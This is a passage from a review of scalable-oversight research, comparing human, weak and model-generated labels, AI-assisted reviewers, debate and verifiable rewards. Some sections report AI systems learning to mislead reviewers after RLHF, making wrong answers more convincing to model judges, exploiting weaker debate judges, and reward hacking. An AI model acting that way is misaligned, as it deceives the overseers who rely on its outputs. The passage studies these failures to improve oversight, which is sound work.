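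The table shows the best accuracy, averaged over three tasks. The last column shows what each mix would buy if the developer spent the whole budget. These counts are rough because the published shares are rounded.

| Budget | Accuracy | Weak share of labels | What the budget buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | all | 170 weak |
| 65 | 70% | all | 650 weak |
| 257 | 77% | nine-tenths | 1,220 weak, 135 correct |
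| 1,025 | 82% | three-tenths | 420 weak, 980 correct |
| 4,097 | 87% | none | 4,097 correct |

Mallen and Belrose distinguish three regimes by budget. In the "quantity-dominant" regime, where the budget is very small, weak labels are best because the developer can't afford enough labels, weak or correct, to finish training. In the "quality-dominant" regime, where the budget is large, correct labels alone are best. In the "mixed" regime between them, weak labels improve the model until their benefit fades, after which money is better spent on correct labels.

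At a budget of 257, weak labels make up nine-tenths of the labels, but they are so cheap that slightly more than half of the money goes to the 135 correct labels. At a budget of 1,025, weak labels make up 30% of the labels but take only about 4% of the money. Even where weak labels help, most of the spending goes to correct ones.

The prices also leave out the 8,000 correct labels that the researchers first used to train the weak labeller on the same task. At one unit each, those would cost almost twice the largest budget in the table. The labeller then labelled up to 50,500 new examples, and spreading its training cost over them would raise the price of each weak label from 0.10 units to at least 0.26. A developer who already had 8,000 correct labels would presumably do better to train the strong model on them directly, since 4,097 were enough for 87% accuracy.

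The design is defensible because the weak labeller can stand for any cheap, unreliable source, including hurried people. The researchers tried several prices for weak labels and found similar patterns. Their results are good evidence about how training responds to a mix of careful and careless labels, but they don't show that a developer can get useful weak labels for a new task without paying experts first.

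Mallen and Belrose think most of the information behind the strong model's accuracy comes from pretraining. After fine-tuning on a few dozen or a few hundred answers, the model did better than chance on new questions about unrelated subjects, which it could hardly have learned from those answers. On this view, labels mainly train the model to use the relevant part of what it learned in pretraining. That would also explain how GPT-4 could outperform its labeller in the OpenAI study.

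Larger models seem to need fewer labels to bring out what they already know. On MMLU questions, 256 or even 1,024 correct labels didn't reliably bring out what Llama-3 8B knew, but they brought out most of what the 70B version knew. GPT-4o mini reached 92% with about the smallest number of examples that OpenAI's fine-tuning service would accept, so the researchers found no budget at which weak labels were worth buying for it. They warn that its earlier training may have made this test unusually easy. Still, the trend fits Shlegeris's suggestion that developers of larger models should buy fewer and more expensive labels.

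The argument applies only to what a model already knows. If no model can yet tell whether a certain kind of code change is safe, there is no such knowledge for a few careful labels to bring out. All the tasks had known answers, and the researchers say it is unclear how far their results apply to work that challenges human experts. Their tests also couldn't measure accuracy above 99%, which checks on dangerous actions might need.

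### Millions of pairs around a human-verified core

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) combined human and model labels differently and on a much larger scale. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, selected 26 million, and trained reward models of up to 8 billion parameters. People took part only in the first of two stages, which covered about a million pairs and ran in eight rounds.

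In each round, reviewers verified a set of pairs under a strict protocol. They could use search engines and AI tools, but the final judgement had to be theirs. The researchers trained a reward model on pairs that model judges had labelled and tested it on the pairs that people had verified. They then retrieved similar pairs from the unverified pool, eight for each pair the reward model got wrong and fewer for each pair it got right, depending on its confidence. For example, if it gave the right response a 75% chance, they retrieved two.

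Several model judges labelled the retrieved pairs. For each pair, the researchers put similar human-verified pairs in the judges' prompts as worked examples, so one human verdict could influence the labels of many similar pairs. They then combined the judges' answers by voting, first among each model's repeated answers and then across models.

The second stage involved no reviewers. The researchers kept a pair if the best reward model from the first stage agreed with its existing label. Otherwise they sent it to the model judges, again with human-verified examples in the prompt. They also trained a separate reward model only on human-verified pairs and used its agreement with the existing labels as a further filter.

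The second stage comes close to testing whether model-generated labels help when human labels are fixed. All the pairs that people had originally labelled went into the first stage, so the second added only pairs with labels from other sources. On an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not produce a better reward model than training on the small starting dataset. With curation, scores rose throughout, and the largest gains came in the second stage.

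An invented example shows how filtering can help without any new human labels. Suppose 70% of the existing labels are right, the reward model is right on 80% of pairs, and their mistakes are independent. The labels and the reward model then agree on 62% of pairs, and about 90% of those labels are right. On the other 38%, only 37% of the existing labels are right, so reversing them would make 63% right. Liu and colleagues reversed labels in the discarded pool, and their 8-billion-parameter model's average score across seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. If the reward model instead tended to make the same mistakes as the original labellers, agreement between them would be much weaker evidence that a label is right.

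The researchers also tested the parts of their method separately, each time beginning with a reward model trained on the filtered starting data. They used only the first of the eight rounds to keep each test manageable.

| Test | Who or what checked the added pairs | Gain in average score |
|---|---|---|
| People or models | Model judges alone | 0.1 |
| People or models | People | 2.3 |
| What reviewers had | Only the conversation and the two responses | 0.4 |
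| What reviewers had | Also model-written notes on the task and the criteria | 1.1 |
| What reviewers had | Also the full protocol, with search, AI tools and running of code | 3.2 |

The third row makes it doubtful that people were far better judges than models, as the first two rows seem to show. Reviewers who saw only the conversation and the two responses added 0.4 points. The three sets of pairs used to compare reviewers' working conditions could differ by up to 0.6 points regardless of those conditions, so 0.4 is hard to distinguish from the 0.1 that model judges added. Most of the human contribution came from checking facts and running code. A model judge with a search engine and the ability to run code might have closed much of the gap, but this test didn't include one.

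Careful checking presumably takes longer than reading two responses, so its advantage would be smaller per hour than per label. But if the full protocol took four times as long as unaided reading, it would still have added twice as much per hour, assuming that four times as many quick labels would add no more than four times the gain.

Placing similar human-verified pairs in the judges' prompts added 0.9 points. Direct human checking added more, but this method takes no further reviewer time, and a developer can repeat it across millions of pairs. The factor-of-two limit on weak judges concerns measurement, so it doesn't apply here.

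Most of the improvement came early. A preliminary 8-billion-parameter model trained on only 1.8% of the 16 million pairs, or about 290,000, outscored the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. These results are scores on tests of reward models, and Liu and colleagues found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 often brought no gain on newer tests. They therefore used seven tests, which included a check for a weakness reviewers often share, favoring a worse response because its style is more attractive. On such pairs, the final model chose the better response 86.5% of the time, compared with 54% for the earlier 70-billion-parameter model.

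### Choosing which items people label

If a model can label most pairs correctly, reviewers can spend their time on the rest. But it is hard to find the model's mistakes without checking every pair.

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used a general-purpose model to label every pair in a dataset and trained a reward model on those labels. They ranked the same pairs by the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. A large positive gap means the label fits the general pattern in the data. A negative gap means the reward model scores the rejected response higher despite having been trained on the opposite label, which suggests that the label is wrong.

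The researchers reversed the labels at the bottom of the ranking without human review and sent pairs from just above them to reviewers. They trained a new reward model on the corrected labels and the pairs whose labels were most likely to be right, then repeated the process. With human labels on 6% to 7% of the pairs, they matched the accuracy of full human labelling. Models trained on the resulting data outperformed models trained on the fully human-labelled data.

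The comparison used two public datasets, Anthropic's chatbot comparisons and the Reddit summaries. Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time, so matching the crowdworkers' labels is a fairly low standard. The selected data may have done better than the full data because the selection removed some of the crowdworkers' mistakes.

Labelling 6% of the pairs is also likely to take more than 6% of the hours, because the method deliberately sends reviewers the hard cases. If 6.5% of pairs go to reviewers and each takes three times as long as an ordinary pair, reviewers would spend about 17% of the time they would need to label the whole dataset. The saving in hours would still be large, but smaller than the saving in labels.

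Systematic error is a more worrying problem. The ranking reveals mistakes that conflict with the general pattern of the labels. If the labelling model consistently labels confident prose as better, the reward model learns that preference as part of the pattern, and the mistaken labels rise to the top of the ranking, where they appear reliable. Xu and colleagues guard against this by asking the user to check a small sample from the top, less than 0.1% of the data, or fewer than 100 pairs in a dataset of 100,000. A sample of that size would reveal that the labelling model had badly misunderstood the task, but probably not that it had a bias affecting one pair in twenty, since five surprising labels in 100 could easily be ordinary disagreement.

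Mallen and Belrose tried a simpler way of choosing examples. After training the strong model on weak labels, they bought correct labels only for the examples it was least certain about. At a budget of 257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, but at larger budgets it made no difference. The method also requires reviewers to be available between two stages of training, which can slow the process considerably.

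In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform for any given division of the pairs between human and model labels, then used the division with the best predicted performance. The resulting mixtures produced better reward models than human labels alone or model-generated labels alone. This suggests that adding model-generated labels can do more than save money, since on some pairs the model's label was more useful for training than the person's.

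All these methods assume that a person judges difficult items better than the model does. That's almost true by definition for preferences about summaries, but the proofs a model is least certain about may also be the ones most reviewers can't judge correctly.

### How judges go out of date

A model judge trained on old labels can also go out of date, so it doesn't remove the need for the on-policy comparisons that Lambert recommends.

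Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured this on olympiad-style mathematics problems. They divided models into an older, weaker group that answered correctly 17% to 26% of the time and a newer, stronger group that did so 42% to 50% of the time. Each test pair held one right and one wrong answer from the same model, and the judge had to choose the right one regardless of their order. They trained three judge models by three methods on the older group's answers, then tested them on both groups.

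All nine judges did worse on the newer answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Outdated training data could explain the drop, but a stronger model's wrong answers may also be harder to spot, whatever data the judge was trained on. Retraining on the newer answers, which helps to separate these explanations, improved every judge's accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

The share of the loss that each judge regained varied widely. One judge, based on Llama-3.1 8B, lost 4.1 points and regained only 0.3, so its old data accounts for little of the loss. Another, based on Mistral 24B, lost 6.2 and regained 5.9. Singh and colleagues found no consistent trend across models or training methods and advise developers to test each judge separately.

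Judges lost even more accuracy on questions absent from their training. They were up to 10.2 points less accurate on these than on new answers to questions they had trained on, and only one of 18 settings showed any improvement. This matters for checking deployed systems, because users constantly ask new questions.

Developers can update an existing judge for each new model instead of training one from scratch. When the researchers continued training the old judges on newer answers, two of the three came within a point of judges trained only on the newer answers, and the third came within 3.3 points. Judges trained on the newer answers also did about as well on old answers as the old judges did.

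Each update still needs correct verdicts on the new responses. In this study an answer key supplied them, so they took no reviewer time. Without one, qualified reviewers would have to supply the verdicts, and a team with a fixed pool of reviewers would have to spend some of their time on this for each new model just to keep its judge as accurate as before.

### Rewards from tests and proofs

The best reply to the worry about reviewer capacity is that some tasks don't need a person to review each output. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known one, or run code against a set of tests. A proof checker such as Lean can verify every step of a formal proof. In their August survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) credit rewards based on such automatic checks with much of the recent progress in mathematical reasoning and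 coding.

Checking outputs with programs can save a great deal of human time. If an expert spends two hours writing a problem and its tests, and the policy attempts the problem 1,000 times during training, the expert's time comes to about seven seconds per attempt, and it falls further with every new attempt. In Naito's terms, the review time $L$ for each output is close to zero, so the volume $V$ can grow almost without limit. ByteDance's training runs, in which test scores kept improving on tasks that programs could check, are consistent with this.

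Known answers can also supply labels for individual steps of a solution. The survey describes Math-Shepherd, in which a model continues a partial solution many times and a program counts how many continuations reach the known answer. If six of eight do, the partial solution scores 0.75. One human answer can therefore produce labels for thousands of steps. The survey also cites comparisons in which labels made this way were less reliable than labels from people or model judges.

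Tests and proof checkers provide information that the policy doesn't already have, as even Rodriguez Dominguez accepts. Methods that reward a model for agreeing with itself add no such information. In one of them, the policy answers a question many times and earns a reward whenever it gives the most common answer. Suppose it gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Sampling more answers makes the wrong one more likely to be the most common, and training then makes the policy give it even more often. Yang and colleagues report that such training often helps at first and may later collapse.

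Model judges can fail in a similar way when they learn from their own verdicts. In the SPELL system, a judge updated only on its own majority votes could accumulate errors until it marked every answer as correct. Its developers limited this drift by checking the judge against questions with known answers. The survey also cites a 2026 result in which policies trained against a model judge learned to make wrong answers more convincing, and the same answers misled judges from other model families. Using several judges from different developers may therefore protect less than it appears to.

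Higher scores after training are weak evidence that a reward was sound. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which random rewards, or rewards for correct formatting alone, improved some models. Training apparently brought out abilities those models already had. Researchers who credit model-generated labels with an improvement therefore need to compare them with uninformative labels, especially if they use only one family of models.

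### What people still have to provide

Automatic checking moves much of the human work to an earlier stage. The table, based on the survey, lists what people usually provide for each kind of reward.

| Reward | What people still provide | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Match with a known answer | An answer to every problem | The checker rejects a right answer in an unfamiliar format |
| Tests of a program | A specification and usually the tests | Incomplete tests reward code that doesn't do what its users need |
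| Formal proof checking | A formal statement of the theorem | The formal statement differs from the intended one |
| Outcome of a game or simulation | Rules, goals and often the simulator | The policy exploits a gap in the rules |
| Agreement among a model's own answers | The problems | A common mistake wins the vote |

Yang and colleagues count a written answer to a problem as human supervision of that problem, even when a program does the scoring, because every new problem needs a new answer. Hiring experts to write these answers is also expensive. Fixed rules require much less human work, since a proof checker or a game can score any number of attempts without anyone writing answers.

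According to the survey, training usually suffers more when these checks accept wrong answers than when they reject right ones. Rejecting right answers mostly slows learning, but if a check accepts a particular kind of wrong answer, the policy can learn to produce it and may then stop improving or get worse. An expert with an hour to review a set of tests might therefore do best to look for incorrect programs that would pass them.

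Many outputs can't be checked this way. Creative writing and open-ended advice have no single right answer, and the quality of a long series of actions may depend on consequences that appear much later. Even in programming, tests cover only what someone thought to test. A change can pass them all and still contain a security flaw, so a team that needs secure code still needs reviewers who can recognise such flaws.

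Models can also write the problems and the tests. The survey describes systems in which one model proposes tasks, another solves them, and a program checks whether the solutions work. This removes another demand on people but creates new ones. The proposed tasks may be trivial, impossible or all alike, and a task writer and a solver that train together can develop conventions that work only between the two of them. Yang and colleagues point out that verifying a generated test suite or simulator may require much of the supervision that generating it was meant to avoid. They recommend keeping some independent evidence in the process, such as fixed outside tests and occasional human audits. The number of audits needn't rise with the number of outputs, but the auditors must be able to recognise a wrong answer that has passed every automatic check.

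## Experiments with people judging AI output with AI help

Human auditors may need help, and AI models can provide it. Researchers have tested several kinds of AI help on hundreds of human judges. Some kinds make verdicts more accurate but often slower, and few experimenters report how many correct verdicts people reach per hour. The clearest saving in reviewer time has come from using a model to select the items people need to see.

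### What each method asks of the reviewer

The simplest kind of help is an AI-written critique, which lists possible errors in an answer for the reviewer to check. This saves time if the reviewer would otherwise have to search for the errors, and it raises accuracy if the reviewer would have missed them. But false alarms take time to dismiss, and reviewers will believe some of them.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two equally capable models argue for opposing answers while a person judges. The method is meant mainly to raise accuracy, on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. It can also save time. Checking a 64-step proof at five minutes a step takes more than five hours, but if a debater who disputes the proof has to name the faulty step, the judge may need to check only that one. The saving disappears if the proof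 is what researchers call an obfuscated argument, one containing a mistake that neither debater can locate.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes recursive reward modelling, in which people first train AI assistants on narrow evaluation tasks that they can judge themselves. They then use those assistants to judge a harder task, train a model on that task, and use the model to help with a still harder one. Later labels may be quicker and more accurate, but people have to label the assistants' work first. If an assistant takes 500 hours of labelling to train and saves half an hour on each later verdict, it takes 1,000 verdicts to recover the time spent training it.

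*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) introduced iterated amplification. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, a model answers those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer by itself, and the next round starts from this stronger model. The method aims to produce accurate answers to questions too large for one person. Each smaller question takes little time, but there may be a great many of them.

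*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) listed recursive reward modelling and iterated amplification among the methods that nobody had yet evaluated on realistic tasks. The evidence from human judges is therefore mostly about critiques, debate and simpler kinds of help.

### Tests where the experimenters know the answer

To measure whether AI help makes judges more accurate, experimenters need questions that they can answer but the judges can't. Bowman and colleagues used "sandwiching", in which a model does better than the non-experts who use it but worse than experts. The non-experts reach the best verdicts they can with the model's help, and experimenters check those verdicts against an answer key or with a panel of experts. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that teams of people and models beat both people alone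 and the model alone on MMLU and on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages.

Another approach is to hide information from the judge. In several debate experiments, the debaters had read a story and the judge had not, so an ordinary reader could stand in for someone who knows less than the AI. The substitution is imperfect because a judge who hasn't read a story can still understand a quotation from it, while someone who knows no topology may gain nothing from a quoted line of a proof.

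The choice of baseline also matters. Many researchers compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer. They usually assign it the wrong answer half the time, so a person who always believes it scores 50%. In "open" consultancy, the model argues for its own answer, as an ordinary assistant would. If that answer is right 90% of the time, a person who always believes the model scores 90%, which is much harder to beat.

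*Confirmation bias* (2025) used this harder baseline in two studies with human judges, and no method it tested had an overall advantage. The researchers knew of no public test in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model.

### Code reviews with an AI critic

OpenAI's 2024 experiment came close to real labelling work. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model, to criticise Python code from ChatGPT's training data. The human reviewers were contractors from the pool that labelled for ChatGPT, and they had a median of five years' Python experience. They could run the code and consult manuals, and took a median of about fifty minutes to write a critique. At that pace, a team with 500 hours a week would write about 600 critiques.

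The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and record what they had changed. Both CriticGPT and plain ChatGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than contractors working alone. On errors the model had made itself, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The contractors made fewer comments than the models and, despite five years' experience, sometimes didn't know the relevant software library, so they were not qualified to review every item.

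Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft wrote much more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone, with fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own critiques. But the assisted critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. The contractors often deleted its comments and less often added their own. CriticGPT's help therefore made people more accurate, but the fifty-minute figure describes people working without help, so we can't tell from it whether CriticGPT saved time.

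The researchers also applied CriticGPT to ChatGPT training answers, most of them not code, that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a second reviewer who saw the critique found a serious problem in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers rated only 6% of "flawless" answers similarly badly.

The critic also chose which answers reviewers saw, so the fourfold difference doesn't show that critiques made people four times as good at spotting problems. Suppose a second reviewer would spot a serious problem in 6% of all "flawless" answers, and the critic flagged a quarter of the answers, including all of that 6%. Reviewers would then find problems in 24% of the flagged answers even without reading the critiques. Whether the difference comes from the critiques or the selection, it helps a team with few reviewers because each second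 review finds more problems, provided the reviewers didn't accept too many false alarms.

McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, but considered it too expensive to test this by training policies with and without critiques. They warned that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones into the labels, and these errors would not average out.

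Training can also make the reviewer's job harder. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people limited time to check a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems. After RLHF, people accepted the model's wrong answers more often, although the model had not become better at the tasks. Reviewers might therefore need more time per label to remain as accurate as before, but an experiment with one time limit can't show how much more.

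### Debate with human judges

Early results, summarised in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), depended on what the judge could see. Short debates in 2022 did not help people answer hard reading questions. In *Debate helps supervise unreliable experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters had read a text hidden from the judge. Khan, Hughes and colleagues also hid the text in *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* (2024). They found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive further improved the judges' accuracy.

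These comparisons measured accuracy, so they don't show whether people reach correct verdicts faster with a debate than by reading the hidden text. An employer of real reviewers could let them read that text.

More recent experiments used claims that people already had opinions about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about the disease. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. When a consultant argued against a judge's initial belief, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7% overall, and from 65.5% to 52.6% among judges with mainstream views.

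Carro and colleagues ran the largest of these debate experiments in 2026, with 507 people who were not experts in the subjects. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims in three turns of at most 100 words each. The judges answered before and after the debate, and about half of them began with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

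Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Consultancy left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. But going by the percentages, debate had only 92 judges and consultancy 80, so the nine-point difference between the final scores could easily be due to chance. The debate group also started below 50%. If the debates had only persuaded people to drop their misconceptions and guess, accuracy would still have risen by almost nine points. With 92 judges, the final 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing.

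Groups were more accurate than individuals. When the researchers combined judges' answers after the debate by a confidence-weighted vote, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. But grouping a fixed pool of judges produces fewer correct verdicts overall. If each group has three members, 65.3% accuracy amounts to 0.22 correct verdicts per judge, compared with 0.58 when each judges a separate item. Discussion took even more time and did not improve accuracy. After groups had talked for three to ten minutes under a coordinator, their members' accuracy was 62.2%, compared with 63.0% just before.

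The judges' confidence may be more useful. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3% of verdicts after the debate were correct, compared with 74.0% of those given with confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A team could accept confident verdicts and spend more time on the rest. It would still have a lot to review, because only 27.6% of verdicts met a threshold of 85, and 75.0% of those were correct.

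### Model judges as stand-ins for people

Model judges cost less than human judges, so researchers can test many more versions of a method with them. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker models in place of human judges. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had models of different abilities play oversight games to estimate how the overseer's chance of winning changes as the gap in ability between the two sides grows.

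Experiments that use a weaker model in place of a human judge can show whether a method works for that model, but not how long a person would take, how tired they would get, or which arguments people find convincing.

Carro and colleagues had people and models judge the same claims and found large differences between them. Before the debate, people were right 41.3% of the time and GPT-5.2 was right 84.9% of the time. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a change that was not quite statistically significant, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A researcher who tested only the last two models would have concluded that debate makes judges worse, and might have dropped a method that seems to help people. Increasing the size of model judge panels from three to seven did not significantly improve final accuracy under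 any voting or discussion rule.

Model judges are also worth studying because they supply training labels. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 results on training with debate. In one, debate training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary AI feedback. In the other, it improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the weaker model that judged them. Neither result measures how much an hour of human review would improve debate training.

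### Sending people only the uncertain items

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind let an AI rater judge most items and gave people only the ones it was unsure about. They used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Specially trained raters had established whether each sentence was accurate. The participants were ordinary online workers, not experienced fact-checkers.

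The AI rater, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, searched the web and rated each sentence up to 50 times. Its verdict was the most common rating, and its confidence was the share of ratings that matched it. The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences. People working without help were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, so the gain might be somewhat smaller on new ones.

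They then tested nine kinds of AI help on uncertain sentences, with about 72 raters in each group. Only showing raters the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, improved accuracy significantly. Individual accuracy on the 280 sentences rose from 67.3% to 73.3%. These raters did better than raters without help when the AI's verdict was right, and no worse when it was wrong.

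Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, but they did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Overall, they were about as accurate as unaided raters. A one-turn debate between opposing AI explanations gave the lowest accuracy, 64.9%, though this was not significantly below the unaided score. The debate had twice as much text as the next longest kind of help, and the researchers suspect that many raters ignored it.

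In a further round, the majority verdict of raters who saw the evidence was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining these verdicts with the AI's on the other sentences gave 91.3% accuracy.

### Correct verdicts per reviewer hour

Higher accuracy doesn't relieve a shortage of reviewers if each verdict takes twice as long. Researchers can compare methods by the number of correct verdicts reviewers reach per hour. This measures progress towards the aim in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* of getting better judgements from the same human time.

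Figures from Jain and colleagues allow a rough calculation of correct ratings per hour. People without help made 25.2 ratings an hour across all the sentences, and 75.1% were correct, which gives 18.9 correct ratings an hour. In the later round, people who saw evidence made 14.8 ratings an hour and were also right about 75.1% of the time on the 280 uncertain sentences, which gives 11.1. The second rate is about two fifths lower, but the second group had harder sentences, so the comparison doesn't show that evidence caused the whole difference.

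It is fairer to compare only the groups that worked on uncertain sentences. Among them, evidence raised individual accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3%, so the same number of ratings included 9% more correct ones. Evidence therefore increases correct ratings per hour only if it lengthens each rating by less than 9%. Every kind of help lengthened the task, and Jain and colleagues describe it as taking much longer with evidence than without help, so evidence probably reduced correct ratings per hour.

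That measure undervalues accuracy, however. Someone who tossed a coin for 600 yes-or-no verdicts an hour would get 300 right without contributing anything. If several people vote on each item and their errors are independent, the number of votes needed for a given reliability is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

where $p$ is the accuracy of a single vote. The expression is about 7.4 for an accuracy of 67.3% and 3.6 for 73.3%. A team would then need only half as many votes with evidence, so each could take twice as long before the team lost anything. The true break-even point is probably lower, because some sentences are harder than others and raters who see the same misleading quotation may make the same mistake.

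For a team that already has a good AI rater, the most useful measure is how many correct verdicts people add per hour. The table shows estimates of this for the 1,918 sentences, assuming 5.5 human ratings for each sentence that people judge.

| Method | Reviewer hours | Correct verdicts | Change from AI alone | Gain per reviewer hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | 1,682 | – | – |
| People judge every sentence | 419 | 1,546 | −136 | none |
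| People judge 280 without help | 61 to 108 | 1,713 | +31 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| People judge 280 with evidence | 104 | 1,751 | +69 | 0.7 |

The lower figure of 61 hours assumes that people without help judged the uncertain sentences as fast as the full set. The higher figure uses 14.2 ratings an hour, the average speed of the ten groups that worked on uncertain sentences. That is probably too slow for people without help, since nine of the ten groups had help.

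Selecting which sentences people reviewed saved far more time than any help with judging them. It cut reviewer hours by roughly three quarters or more, and the combined verdicts were more accurate than the AI's alone. With this selection, giving raters evidence appears to have been worth the time it took, even if unaided raters worked at the fastest speed assumed in the table. But each correct verdict that people added took about an hour and a half of rating time, although a single rating took about four minutes.

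The improvement with evidence may have come from practice. The round with evidence was open to everyone who had taken part before, while the unaided ratings in the table came from the first round. In a later round, when the pool had more practice, unaided individual accuracy on the full set was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. Combining the AI's verdicts with majority votes then gave 90.3% accuracy without help and 90.5% with evidence. That difference is about four sentences, so showing evidence to practised raters no longer seemed worth the extra time. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate on the uncertain sentences.

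Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus that doubled their hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy. These raters worked more slowly, but their overall accuracy on the uncertain sentences did not rise significantly. Where the AI was wrong, however, unaided raters offered the bonus were right 67.1% of the time, compared with 61.4% for those without it. This suggests that extra care can help on the items where people are needed.

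Experimenters can also limit reviewing time directly. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed 12 court cases each, with or without an AI assistant, and had at most ten minutes per case. The website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied, so running out of time counted as approval. The cases were not AI output, but a design like this shows how much AI help achieves under a fixed time limit, which is closer to what a team short of reviewing time needs to know.

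### Help that makes people repeat the model's mistakes

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) suggests that Google DeepMind's success may be hard to repeat on other tasks. It found that combining human and AI answers raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. The AI was wrong and people were right on just 8.9% of items, so even a perfect way of choosing between them could have added no more than 8.9 points.

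Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, looked for tasks where people could contribute more. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 items, including deceptive chatbot messages, unsafe plans for household robots and factual questions. Majority votes of three unaided people were right 62.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. On 12.7% of items, people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so always picking the correct answer when they differed would have raised accuracy to 78.0%.

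The researchers could not find a reliable way to make that choice. They tested 260 combinations of task, type of help and confidence measure. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the combined answers averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. The models' confidence was a weak guide to whether their answers were right. Sonnet stated higher confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one only 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Jain and colleagues' method depended on an AI rater whose confidence tracked its accuracy well, and a team can't assume that its own model's confidence will do the same.

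Shi and colleagues also tested two kinds of help. In the first, raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, with reasons for each. In the second, Gemini divided the task into smaller questions and answered the ones it was confident about, leaving the rest to the rater. This resembles how iterated amplification splits questions, except that the model did the splitting. On one set of questions about culture, Gemini answered 96% of the smaller questions, so raters mostly reviewed its answers.

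Average accuracy barely changed, at 61.7% with the first method and 64.5% with the second, but people made fewer useful corrections. On items that Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with Sonnet's suggestions, or about 220 fewer corrections across the 3,957 items. On items that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's help. People became more accurate on items the models already got right, where a team with access to the model needs their help least.

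Shi and colleagues timed each item and found that raters who took much longer were not consistently more accurate. In one case, raters had to choose which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. Three raters without help took between 27 and 80 seconds, and all chose correctly. Three others worked through Gemini's smaller questions, nearly all of which favoured the wrong reply. They took between 57 and 347 seconds, and all chose wrongly. Help can also make people faster and less accurate. Three raters without help spent 22 to 50 seconds on a deceptive message about a user's gender, and all recognised the deception. Two of the three who saw Sonnet's suggestions missed it, and the two reliable timings from that group were 9 and 28 seconds.

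Shi and colleagues collected the assisted and unaided ratings in separate studies without randomly assigning raters, so differences between the groups may explain some of the change. The raters were general online workers, who may defer to a model more readily than specialists would. But the fall in accuracy where the model was wrong appeared with two methods and two models, and Jain and colleagues saw the same pattern when they showed raters the AI's reasoning and verdict. A team that measures only its reviewers' average accuracy would miss this fall.

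## How reviewers perform under heavier load

A team that can't hire more qualified reviewers can ask its current ones to judge more outputs, either by spending less time on each or by working longer. Spending less time measurably worsens reviews in at least one profession. Naito cites evidence that after patent examiners get promotions that cut their hours per application, they search less, grant more patents, and grant patents that are less valid on average.

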